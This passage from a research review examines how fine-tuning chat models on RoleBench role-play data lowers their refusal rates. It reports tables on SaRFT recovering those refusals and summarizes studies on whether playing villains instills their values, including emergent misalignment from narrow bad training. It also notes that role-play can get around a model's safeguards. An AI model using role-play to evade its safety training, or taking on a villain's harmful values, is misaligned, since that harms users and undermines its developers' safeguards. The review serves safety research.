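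| Model | Refusals: original | Fine-tuned | SaRFT | RoleBench: original | Fine-tuned | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in all three models, with almost no loss in RoleBench score. With LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, refusals were within two points of the original models', but RoleBench scores were 1.1 to 1.4 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

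Most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right examples. Flagging the same number of Llama's examples at random still raised refusals from 73.0% to 82.9%, about 70% of the full improvement. Staying close to the original model on almost any part of the data seems to help.

Without CUS scores, the results don't show whether SaRFT keeps the character's voice, and the flagged examples give some reason to worry. The replies flagged for Gaston were his more abrasive and exaggerated ones, which also sound most like him. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those replies could make Gaston safer but blander, and the blandness would barely affect the RAW and SPE scores.

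### Does a character's voice bring its values along?

A model that refuses less may have adopted a villain's values, or it may only have lost the habit of refusing. Newer studies examine models' internal workings to find out which.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested role-playing models on false beliefs from the past. A model playing Darwin, for example, should believe that light travels through an invisible aether. They had the model assert the claim in character, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagree. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true.

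Prompting changed what Llama-3.3-70B said but had little effect on the probe. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure, written by Claude, had similar results. The fine-tuned model played the figures convincingly but defended their false beliefs only 14% of the time, often backing down while staying in character. A deeper method taught the model a written description of the figure's voice and worldview, then trained it on the figure's self-reflections. After this training, the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and the shift on the probe was somewhat larger.

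Training on RoleBench resembles the shallower method, which suggests that it mostly teaches a model to act out a character rather than adopt the character's beliefs. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested factual beliefs, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, and their findings may not apply to moral views, such as Freddy Krueger's approval of murder.

The evidence on values comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a shared internal structure behind this in Qwen2.5-14B. About 82% of it lay outside the structure associated with style, so a model can probably learn a rough manner of speaking without most of the bad character. Blocking the shared structure during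 training cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Nobody seems to have tried this with a model role-playing a villain, where it might also remove some of the villainy the role needs.

Content and format also matter. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replies written as an evil character pushed a model further in an internal "evil" direction than incorrect advice did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same material did.

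RoleBench also uses that second format, which is a reason to be cautious about including villains in style data. Its content is much milder, though, since most of its Krueger replies are about things like word lists and grammar. These studies suggest that a villain's wording alone changes a model's values little, and that the risk grows when the replies also show the villain's attitudes. The cleanest test would be to train one model on kind, honest answers in Krueger's voice and another on cruel answers in a plain voice.

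### RoleLLM's safeguards

Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that role-playing can get around a model's safeguards, and that misuse of RoleLLM could produce content reflecting the "violent, explicit, or discriminatory traits" of some characters. They recommend automatic moderation of the model's output, continued work on detecting and reducing bias, openness about how the system works and what it can't do, and a way for users to report problems. They say researchers and users are responsible for using it ethically.

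These are sensible measures for a chat service. A moderation filter could block a harmful reply whether it came from the prompt or the training. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) states the trade-off more directly. Its method makes immoral characters more convincing and, according to its ethics statement, therefore more useful to a malicious user.

Training on RoleBench could itself weaken a model's refusals, a risk that Wang and colleagues' statement doesn't mention. This matters more when fine-tuning a modern chat model on the same data than it did for RoleLLaMA, because the original LLaMA-7B had no safety training to lose. The simplest precaution, which their list omits, is to add some in-character refusals to the training examples.
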